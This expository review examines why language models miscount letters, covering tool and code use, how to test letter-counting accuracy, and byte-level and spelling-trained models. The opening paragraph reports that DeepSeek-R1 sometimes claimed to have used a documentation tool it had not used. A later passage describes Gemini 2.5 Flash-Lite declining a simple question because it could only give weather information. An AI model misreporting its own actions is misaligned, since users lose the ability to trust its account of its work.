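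Models differ in how readily they run code. *From Proof to Program* (2025) used maths problems chosen to encourage code, and Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8 per cent of them and GPT-5 on 73.7 per cent. GPT-5 may not have needed it for the rest. In *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 had a tool for looking up software documentation but seldom used it, even when the prompt urged it to, and sometimes claimed to have used it when it had not.

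Models also often call tools they don't need. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, gave six open models tasks of varying difficulty, including arithmetic, ciphers and predicting what a short program prints. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Extra calls add time and expense but do little harm to the accuracy of a letter count. Trying to prevent them with prompts did more harm. Telling models that the tools were expensive also made them skip calls they needed. When the prompt asked Llama-3.3-70B to reason first about whether it needed a tool, its accuracy fell from 83.1 to 47.9 per cent, because it wrote that it would call the tool and then never made a valid call.

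The models that Chen and colleagues tested on arithmetic puzzles always wrote code when the prompt began "Use code to answer the following question". For letter questions, telling the model to use code is therefore safer than asking it to decide whether to.

The program can also fail. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini wrote the two characters `\n` instead of a line break, so every program longer than one line crashed. The smaller and earlier GPT-5-nano followed the same instructions correctly, as did the newest GPT-5.6 models. A model can also ignore a correct result, which *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), a study of maths problems, calls "tool ignored".

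Giving a model a tool can make it worse at questions that don't need one. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. With no tool, the models answered 98.2 per cent correctly. With a related but useless tool available, such as a lookup for astronomical data, they answered 63.5 per cent correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4 to 23.4 per cent, though it called the tool in only 7.8 per cent of cases. In one example, it could name an anemometer with no tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost unaffected.

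When a question did need the tool, the six models called it in 86 to 100 per cent of cases. Paturi and colleagues tested narrow lookup tools, and a general code tool may not have the same effect. Still, the psychologist gains nothing by offering a letter-counting tool while the model rates concreteness, so it is better to leave it out. If one conversation has to cover both rating and letter counting, it helps to add a sentence to the instructions saying what the tool is for, though this only brought Flash-Lite back to 64.4 per cent.

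For more than a handful of words, the most reliable method is to ask the model for a program, test it on words with known answers, and run it outside the conversation. This takes one model call however long the list is, and anyone can repeat the result later. When a chat product runs the code, the user should open the record of the run, if one is shown, and check that the program actually measures the word, with something like `len` or `count`, and that its output matches the model's answer.

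### Testing a model that has to answer alone

When a model can't use code, for example in a product that has no code tool, it should be tested on material similar to what it will work on, with the same prompt and settings. Code can supply the correct answers in advance. The test should score the model's final answer and not its working, since a model can spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters, as ChatGPT's voice mode did with the e's in *seventeen*.

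Errors become more frequent as words get longer, so the sample should contain equal numbers of short and long words. If 3 per cent of the words in the real material have 12 letters or more, a random sample of 300 would contain about nine of them, too few to estimate their error rate reliably. The next table uses invented results to show the arithmetic for a sample of 75 words from each of four length bands.

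| Letters in the word | Share of real material | Exactly right | Off by one | Further off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 55% | 75 of 75 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 to 8 | 30% | 74 of 75 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 to 11 | 12% | 69 of 75 | 5 | 1 |
| 12 or more | 3% | 57 of 75 | 14 | 4 |

The model got 275 of the 300 words right, or 91.7 per cent, but that figure gives long words far too much weight. Weighting each band by its share of the real material gives 0.55 × 100 + 0.30 × 98.7 + 0.12 × 92 + 0.03 × 76 = 97.9 per cent. Both the weighted figure and the 76 per cent for the longest words belong in a report of the test, because a study of technical vocabulary would depend mostly on those words.

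The off-by-one column helps to judge how much the errors matter. For a filter that keeps words of five to seven letters, miscounting a six-letter word as seven does no harm, but miscounting an eight-letter word as seven lets it through. If the model will only apply such a filter, the test should include plenty of words of four, five, seven and eight letters.

For letter counts, the sample also needs equal numbers of each correct answer. Otherwise a model that defaults to 1, as some models Datta and colleagues tested did, would score well. A table of correct answers against the model's answers makes this bias obvious.

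#### Comparing two prompts

Two prompts should be tested on the same words, because some words are harder than others and one prompt could otherwise get an easier sample. Suppose prompt A gets 270 of 300 words right and prompt B gets 282, with 6 words that only A gets right and 18 that only B gets right. Only those 24 words help show which prompt is better, because the prompts do equally well on the rest.

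If the prompts were equally good, each of these 24 words would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 6 to 18 is then

2 × [C(24,0) + C(24,1) + … + C(24,6)] / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.023

where C(24,k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of 24. A split this uneven would be unlikely by chance, so B is probably better. If the same totals had come from two separate samples of 300 words, the corresponding probability would be about 0.07, and the comparison would have been inconclusive.

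#### What a perfect score shows

A model that makes no mistakes in the test may still make some later. If its true error rate is π and errors are independent, the probability of no errors in n words is (1 − π)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of π that makes this probability 5 per cent, which gives

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The formula comes from medical research, where *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses it for trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the approximation 3/n for samples of more than 30, and warns that seeing no side effects doesn't prove that a treatment has none.

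| Words tested, all correct | Highest plausible error rate | Possible errors in 5,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 300 |
| 100 | 3% | 150 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |

If the test finds one error in 300 words instead of none, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1 to about 1.6 per cent. The limit has to be calculated separately for each length band, so 75 correct answers out of 75 long words still allow an error rate of up to 4 per cent for that band. These limits hold only for the model, prompt and kind of text tested, so the test has to be run again if the provider replaces the model.

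#### Why errors in long words do not average out

When a model's errors are concentrated in long words and mostly go in one direction, they shift the average, especially for texts with more long words. If the errors were equally common in both directions and in short and long words, they would mostly cancel out.

Suppose two texts contain only 5-letter and 12-letter words. The 12-letter words make up 10 per cent of text A and 30 per cent of text B. The model always gets the length of the 5-letter words right, but reports 40 per cent of the 12-letter words as having 11 letters.

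| Measure | Text A | Text B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average length | 5.70 | 7.10 | 1.40 |
| Average length from the model | 5.66 | 6.98 | 1.32 |
| True share of words with 12 or more letters | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Share from the model | 6% | 18% | 12 points |

The average for text B is 0.12 letters too low. This error hardly matters in a sample of 100 words, where the standard error (how much the average varies by chance from sample to sample) is about 0.32 letters. With 10,000 words the standard error falls to 0.03, but the average is still 0.12 too low, so a larger sample would make the wrong figure look more reliable.

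The effect on the share of long words is much greater, because an error of one letter can move a word below the limit. The model gets 92 per cent of the words in the two texts combined right, but it understates the difference between their shares of long words by two-fifths.

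## Models that read bytes or are trained on spelling

Someone who can train or choose a model has options beyond prompting. They can keep the tokens and teach the model their spelling, or use a byte-level model, which takes the raw bytes of the text as input. Comparing byte-level and subword models is the strongest test of whether tokens cause letter errors. If they do, a model that receives every letter should make fewer of these errors than a subword model with the same training. Most published comparisons change the training as well as the input, so the few that separate the two effects are the strongest evidence.

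### Adding spelling to a subword model

A model that always receives *newest* as one token gets little evidence that the word contains *new* and *est*. In 2019, Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita proposed a remedy for translation systems called BPE-dropout. The tokeniser skips each merge with a small probability while encoding the training text. With the merges from the toy corpus, *newest* would usually stay one token but would sometimes become *new + est* or *n + e + w + est*.

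Sims and colleagues adapted the idea to large language models in *StochasTok* (2025). After normal tokenisation, they randomly replace some tokens with two shorter tokens that spell the same string. Models trained this way were better at counting letters and finding substrings, and further training of this kind also improved already trained models. Kaushal and Mahowald had earlier found a small gain from random splits in simple word embeddings. However, the method still teaches spelling indirectly, because a split into *new + est* reveals letters only to a model that has learned how to spell *new* and *est*.

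*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* puts the letters into the embedding itself. For each token, the model looks up the ordinary embedding and a learned embedding for each of the token's first 16 bytes. It rotates each byte's embedding by an amount that depends on the byte's place in the token, adds the results, and averages the sum with the ordinary embedding:

e(t) = ½ × [ e_tok(t) + (1/α) × Σᵢ R(bᵢ, i) ]

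Here e_tok(t) is the ordinary embedding of token t, R(bᵢ, i) is the rotated embedding of its i-th byte, and α is a constant that keeps the two parts about equally large. For *berry*, the sum includes r twice. Without the rotation, the byte embeddings of *was* and *saw* would have the same sum. The change adds only 256 embeddings to a vocabulary of about 100,000 and does not lengthen the input.

The study trained two models of about 900 million parameters on the same text in the same order, one with ordinary embeddings and one with the new kind. It then tested both with questions about words of 4 to 10 letters, after three worked examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

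| Task | Ordinary embeddings | Spelling embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6 | 27.4 |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| Write the word backwards | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two models differed only in their embeddings, so the gain of 14.8 points on counting is good evidence that some counting errors occur because tokens hide the letters. The better model still got nearly three in four counts wrong. When asked to reverse a word, both models usually wrote it forwards, for example *wheat* instead of *taehw*. The sum of byte embeddings supplies much of the information needed for counting, but reversal requires writing the letters in a new order, and ordinary text gives little practice in that.

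Spelling embeddings also made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary text. They lowered the test loss from 2.912 to 2.897, about the same gain as from 8 per cent more training computation. Without the rotation, which encodes letter order, the loss was 2.899, so most of the gain came from information about which letters a token contains, not their order. In a smaller model, the advantage remained with ten times as much training text.

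### How a byte-level model groups its input

Feeding single bytes to a standard model makes the input much longer, so processing it takes more computation. Most recent byte-level models reduce this computation by grouping bytes into patches inside the network. A patch works like a token but does not have to come from a fixed vocabulary, and other parts of the model can still use the individual bytes.

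Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2025), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, describe a model from Meta that groups bytes by how predictable they are. It works as follows:

1. A small byte-level model with 100 million parameters reads the text and estimates how uncertain each byte was before it appeared.
2. Wherever that uncertainty is high, a new patch starts.
3. A small network called the local encoder gives each byte an embedding, adds embeddings for the groups of three to eight bytes that end there, and condenses each patch into one list of numbers.
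4. A large transformer processes the patches as it would process tokens. It does most of the computation.
5. Another small network, the local decoder, combines the large transformer's output with the encoder's numbers for single bytes and writes the text one byte at a time.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(xᵢ) = −Σᵥ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The sum runs over the 256 possible bytes v, and p(v) is the probability the small model gives to v at position i. After *strawb*, it might give 98 per cent to e and 2 per cent to one other letter, which is an entropy of 0.14 bits. After a space, it might give equal probability to 16 letters, which is an entropy of 4 bits. With a threshold of 2 bits, a new patch would start at the first letter of the next word but not at the e in *strawberry*.

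The version that did best on general benchmarks used a slightly different rule, starting a patch wherever the entropy rose by more than a set amount from one byte to the next. Its patches averaged 4.5 bytes, close to the 4.4-byte average of Llama 3's tokens. With eight-byte patches, the large transformer runs about half as often, which cuts the computation nearly in half.

Training such a model from scratch is expensive. Ai2, the research institute behind the open Olmo models, says that byte-level models had remained a research curiosity because they could not keep pace with improvements in subword training. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, convert a finished subword model instead. They start from Olmo 3 with seven billion parameters, keep its large network, and replace the tokeniser and the output layer with small byte-level parts. The converted model handles a phrase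 such as *the flowerbed* in these steps:

1. Each byte gets its own embedding, plus Olmo's old embedding for the longest token that ends at that byte. At the r of *flower*, for example, this could be the embedding of *␣flower*.
2. A small network reads the bytes in order, so the numbers for each byte also reflect the bytes before it.
3. A boundary predictor compares the numbers for each byte with those for the next one and decides whether the patch ends there.
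4. The numbers for the last byte of each patch go into Olmo's original network.
5. The model adds that network's output to the numbers for the single bytes. Another small network then predicts the next byte and whether a patch ends after it, which makes 512 possible outputs (256 bytes, each with or without an ending).

The boundary score is ½ × (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two lists of numbers after a learned transformation. It ranges from 0 when the lists point the same way to 1 when they point in opposite directions. A patch ends when the score passes a threshold.

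The predictor needs the next byte because the text so far can be ambiguous. After *flower*, the word may be complete, or it may continue as *flowers* or *flowerbed*. Without the next byte, the predictor would have to either cut both longer words after *flower* or cut *flowerbed* too late, after *flowerb*. One byte of look-ahead lets it keep *flowers* whole and divide *flowerbed* into *flower* and *bed*.

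Minixhofer and colleagues trained the predictor to reproduce the boundaries of Olmo's BPE tokeniser, and it soon matched them at more than 99 per cent of bytes. Bolmo therefore groups text almost exactly as BPE does. The main difference is that single letters remain available when the model writes its answer, so Bolmo is a useful test of how much hiding letters harms a model's performance.

The conversion has two stages. In the first, which uses 9.8 billion tokens of text, the new parts learn to imitate the subword model while its large network stays unchanged. In the second, the whole model trains on another 39.3 billion tokens.

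### What byte-level models gained on letters

Pagnoni and colleagues compared their byte-level model with a Llama 3 model trained on about the same amount of the same text. Both had eight billion parameters. On CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and editing tasks on common words, the byte-level model scored 54.1 per cent and the Llama model 27.5 per cent. The byte-level model scored 99.9 per cent both at spelling words out and at joining separate letters into words, so its remaining errors came from other tasks, such as editing.

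More training text can replace some of what bytes provide. Pagnoni and colleagues also gave the models a multiple-choice test with its text distorted by random capitals, missing characters or repeated ones. The byte-level model scored 64.3 and the matched Llama model 56.9, but Llama 3.1, trained on sixteen times as many tokens as the matched model, also scored 64.3. Reading bytes helped little with writing out the pronunciation of words, where the byte-level model scored 13.0, the matched model 11.8 and Llama 3.1 18.9.

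Byte-level models compare even less well with subword models when the models are trained independently. In tests by Minixhofer and colleagues, three earlier byte-level models of about seven billion parameters scored between 50.8 and 54.2 on CUTE, while the subword model Olmo 3 scored 56.9. Among models of about one billion parameters, two versions of the byte-level H-Net scored 17.4 and 24.2, while the subword model OLMo 2 scored 27.5. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that letter knowledge comes mainly from the scale of training, and that Olmo 3 was probably trained on much more text than the byte-level models.

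Bolmo did far better. "Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes", the Bolmo study, appeared in *Nature* in October 2026. According to LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), converting a model to read bytes takes less than one per cent of the usual training and largely preserves the original model's performance. 何 (2026), in *AI聊天機器人學會「逐位元」閱讀 精細理解文字能力大躍進*, reports published scores on character tasks of 78.1 for Bolmo and 54.3 for Olmo 3. The preprint's averages over two letter benchmarks were 75.1 and 56.0.

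#### The control

Those scores don't isolate the effect of reading bytes, because Bolmo's training data also included spelling exercises. Minixhofer and colleagues generated them with the software behind CUTE from a list of 150,000 English words, leaving out CUTE's test words. The model had to spell words, reverse them, and swap, delete or replace letters. These exercises made up only about 0.04 per cent of the data.

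To separate the two changes, Minixhofer and colleagues also continued training the original subword model on Bolmo's data, as a control, for the same amount of training as the second stage. The second column of scores shows the results. CUTE and EXECUTE measure letter skills, with EXECUTE covering similar tasks in eight languages. The other two rows are averages over general benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 after continued training | Bolmo |
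|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE | 56.9 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| EXECUTE | 55.1 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Maths | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Code | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |

On CUTE, continued training raised the subword model's score by 16.0 points and the conversion to bytes added 5.7, so about three-quarters of Bolmo's gain came without any change to the tokens. On EXECUTE the share was 85 per cent, although the exercises were all in English. Continued training also accounts for most of the loss in maths, which Minixhofer and colleagues attribute to the narrower data and the training set-up.

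These shares do not cleanly separate the causes, because the preprint gives no scores for a Bolmo trained without the exercises. Minixhofer and colleagues write that byte-level models did not otherwise acquire letter skills in such a short training run. Results from a one-billion-parameter version also suggest that access to letters helped little until the main network had been trained on them. After the first stage, this version could read bytes but its main network was unchanged, and it scored 28.8 on CUTE, against 27.5 for its source model. After the second stage it scored 60.0.

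The training exercises closely resemble the test, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with its question types. A model trained to delete letters from 150,000 words may not be better at other tasks, such as finding the longest word in a paragraph.

### The same training with tokens and with bytes

*Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, September 2026) comes closest to changing only the input. It compares small models trained from scratch on the same English text, some with subword tokens and some with bytes. The smaller models had 12 layers and about 100 million parameters and were trained on a billion words. The larger ones had 24 layers and about 400 million parameters and were trained on four billion.

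They then trained every model on 500 exercises for each of 12 CUTE tasks, once on the exercises alone and once on general text with the exercises mixed in as 1 per cent of the total, which is closer to how a developer would train a general model. The exercises came from the collection that Minixhofer and colleagues built.

After training on the exercises alone, the smaller byte model scored 94.0 per cent and the subword model scored 35.5 per cent. The next table shows the larger models, with speeds relative to the pure byte model. A "word layer" processes one position per word instead of one per byte.

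| Model with 24 layers | Exercises only | Exercises as 1% of text | Speed in training | Speed in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes in every layer | 97.5 | 55.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 byte layers spread among 18 word layers | 91.8 | 44.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 18 word layers, with 1 byte layer before and 5 after | 92.0 | 17.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Subword tokens | 46.4 | 33.1 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Trained on the same text and exercises, the pure byte model did about twice as well as the subword model when it could concentrate on spelling. The subword model had to recall the letters of each token in a test word, and it had probably learned few of them after only a few billion words of training. This fits Cosma and colleagues' finding that spelling appears late in training, and later still with larger vocabularies. The gap would therefore probably be narrower for a commercial model trained on trillions of words.

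Training mattered just as much in this experiment. Reducing the exercises to 1 per cent of the text cut the larger byte model's score from 97.5 to 55.8, although it received every letter in both cases. The design with word layers in the middle, which is most like Bolmo and the Byte Latent Transformer, did worse than the subword model in the mixed setting.

Edman and Fraser also tested which part of the network needs access to individual letters. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Among the smaller models, one in which 10 of the 12 layers were word layers scored 0.0 on the exercises. The score rose to 64.0 when the attention parts of those ten layers worked on bytes, but only to 1.4 when the feed-forward parts did instead. Letter tasks seem to depend on the network's ability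 to attend to individual letters in most of its layers, and designs that group bytes early lose much of that ability.

On three general benchmarks, the smaller byte and subword models averaged 41.2 and 42.4 respectively, so using bytes made little difference. Edman and Fraser recommend alternating byte and word layers when speed matters. In the larger models, the alternating design trained twice as fast as the pure byte model and used less than half the memory.

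### Why some models do almost perfectly in Amharic

A standard subword model can also end up reading bytes, because BPE builds few tokens for scripts that are rare in its training text. In Amharic, an Ethiopian language, the average word has 3.7 characters but takes 7.7 tokens, since tokenisers often leave the characters as separate bytes. *EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025) tested five families of open models on spelling and editing tasks in eight languages. Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.4 per cent in Amharic and above 95 per cent in Tamazight and Santali, whose scripts are rarer still, compared with 75.2 per cent in English.

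Lack of practice in English does not explain the English result, so the researchers tested two altered versions of the English words. In one, they gave the model the words as separate bytes. In the other, they used a cipher to replace each Latin letter with an Amharic character, so the model did the same tasks on words it could not recognise. The table gives Llama 3.3's scores.

| Task | Normal English | English as bytes | English in cipher | Amharic |
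|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a letter after another | 13.5 | 20.9 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Delete a letter | 67.5 | 78.8 | 98.9 | 97.6 |
| Replace a letter | 51.4 | 61.5 | 95.5 | 96.6 |
| Swap two letters | 12.7 | 29.0 | 98.3 | 93.7 |
| Join a spelled-out word | 99.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 75.2 | 39.4 | 98.0 | 96.4 |

The cipher result shows that the model could already insert and swap characters with only four examples in the prompt and no extra training, so a lack of that ability does not explain its errors in English.

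However, feeding English words to the model as bytes, which let it see their letters, raised the four letter-editing scores by only 7 to 16 points, and the model failed almost completely on most tasks with whole words. Edman and colleagues attribute this to what the model has learned about English, because models tend to produce real words and grammatical sentences, and do so less in a language they hardly know. Yang and colleagues' finding that models rebuild words from separate letters fits this explanation, since a model can rebuild *there* from its letters but a cipher contains no real word to rebuild. English had also rarely appeared as single bytes in the model's training data, and its answers often contained random capitals, extra spaces or endless repetition.

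The cipher both separates the characters and disguises the words, so the experiment can't say how much each contributes. The pattern also varies between models:

| Model | Amharic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 95.9 | 75.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 85.3 | 71.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 41.9 | 62.1 |

Both Qwen models did worse in Amharic than in English, so rare scripts are not easier for every model. Edman and colleagues expect the high Amharic scores to fall as models train on more Amharic.

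Splitting text into bytes does not help with questions about the visual components of Chinese characters, because the bytes do not record them. *EXECUTE* tested models on breaking characters into these components, and the best model scored 16.4 per cent.

### How much of the error is due to tokens

Both hidden letters and training affect how well models answer letter questions. Byte-level input alone is not enough. The Byte Latent Transformer could spell almost perfectly but still got nearly half of CUTE wrong, and the independently trained byte-level models did no better than Olmo 3. Training does not explain everything either, since models with the same training performed differently with tokens and with bytes. Edman and Fraser found a large gap, and a smaller one remained between Bolmo and its control.

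The evidence fits a combined account better. Tokens make spelling hard to learn, and training determines how much spelling a model has learned and whether it has practised using it. If so, the advantage of bytes should be large for a small model trained on little text and should shrink as a subword model learns more spellings. The two best-controlled comparisons show this pattern. The advantage is 22.7 points in Edman and Fraser's larger models with mixed training, and 5.7 points in seven-billion-parameter models built on a far longer training run. However, the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove the trend.

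For models of that size, the best estimate is that spelling practice matters about three times as much as reading bytes, at least on tasks like CUTE's. Neither figure transfers directly to the largest commercial models. 何 reports that the conversion has been tested only up to about eight billion parameters, and no published comparison pairs a frontier subword model with a byte-level twin. Tokens probably have little remaining effect on common words for a strong model that can reason first. Bytes should keep more of their advantage on product codes, rare names and other strings whose tokens the model has seldom seen, because more practice on ordinary words can't supply the missing spellings.

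This also helps to explain why Xu and Ma saw no improvement when they separated the letters in a prompt. The separation changed the model's input but not its training, much like the byte version of English in *EXECUTE*. Their result doesn't show that the model would have made the same errors if it had been trained on letters from the start.

Dai and Fan's models lost count in long rows of identical items, and reading bytes would probably not help with this. A byte-level model has to process more positions for the same text, so it could do even worse on long counts, though nobody seems to have tested this.

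### Why BPE remains the standard

The main drawback of pure byte models is the extra computation they need. Edman and Fraser's subword models wrote text about three times as fast as their pure byte models, and the larger subword model also trained three times as fast with about half the memory. Grouping bytes into patches recovers much of this speed but, in their experiments, loses some of the improvement on letter-level tasks.

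Bolmo is nearly as fast as Olmo 3, a subword model. It writes about 125 bytes a second, compared with about 150 for Olmo 3, and reads 72,000 bytes in about 1 second, while Olmo 3 takes 0.8. With patches of about 6.6 bytes or more, Bolmo is faster. Minixhofer and colleagues measured this with one request at a time, whereas commercial services process requests in batches. Batching is harder with patches, because texts with the same number of bytes can produce different numbers of patches. Pagnoni and colleagues note that existing software suits token-based models and that their own model may be slower in practice than its operation count suggests.

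Developers have also invested heavily in subword models, including the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Bolmo can reuse some of this work. Minixhofer and colleagues subtracted the parameters of Olmo 3 before instruction training from those of the instruction-trained version, then added the difference to Bolmo's main network. Without further training, Bolmo's score on a test of following instructions rose from 31.1 to 67.4 per cent, about level with the instruction-trained Olmo's 66.9. The method doesn't work for every model, since it depends on how much the later training changed the embeddings.

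Most users would notice little benefit from converting a model to read bytes. Converted models do about as well as their originals on general tests, and sometimes slightly worse. On HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, Bolmo solved 40.6 per cent on its first attempt and Olmo 3 solved 49.0 per cent. With 16 attempts at each task, Bolmo solved 74.7 per cent and Olmo 3 solved 71.1 per cent. LMU Munich names biological sequences as a likely use, but the preprint's benchmarks include no DNA or protein tasks.

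A developer who mainly wants better spelling can get most of it by adding exercises to a subword model's training. The continued training of Olmo 3 shows that this works but can reduce general ability, since the model's maths score fell by 5.5 points. Xu and Ma similarly found that training Llama 3 on letter counts made it worse at other letter questions. It is therefore worth mixing several kinds of exercise with ordinary text and checking general benchmarks afterwards. For a narrow job that needs only exact string edits, a small pure byte model is a reasonable choice. Edman and Fraser's longest training run took about five days on a single graphics processor. If someone can write down the rule, a short program is better.

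The case for byte-level models is stronger outside English, where vocabularies built mostly from English text split words into more pieces. The Byte Latent Transformer scored 9.83 BLEU when translating into English from languages with little training data, compared with 7.58 for the matched Llama model.

The efficiency argument for BPE may also weaken. Cartesia's *From Tokens to Bytes I*, a company blog post of 28 October 2026, reports that a new H-Net matches an open subword model with three billion parameters while using a tenth of the computing power and data. An H-Net learns where to cut the text during training, and it can do so in stages. In the company's example, it first divides *The end of tokens* into four words and then groups them as *The end of* and *tokens*. Savings of that size would give developers a reason other than spelling to drop BPE.
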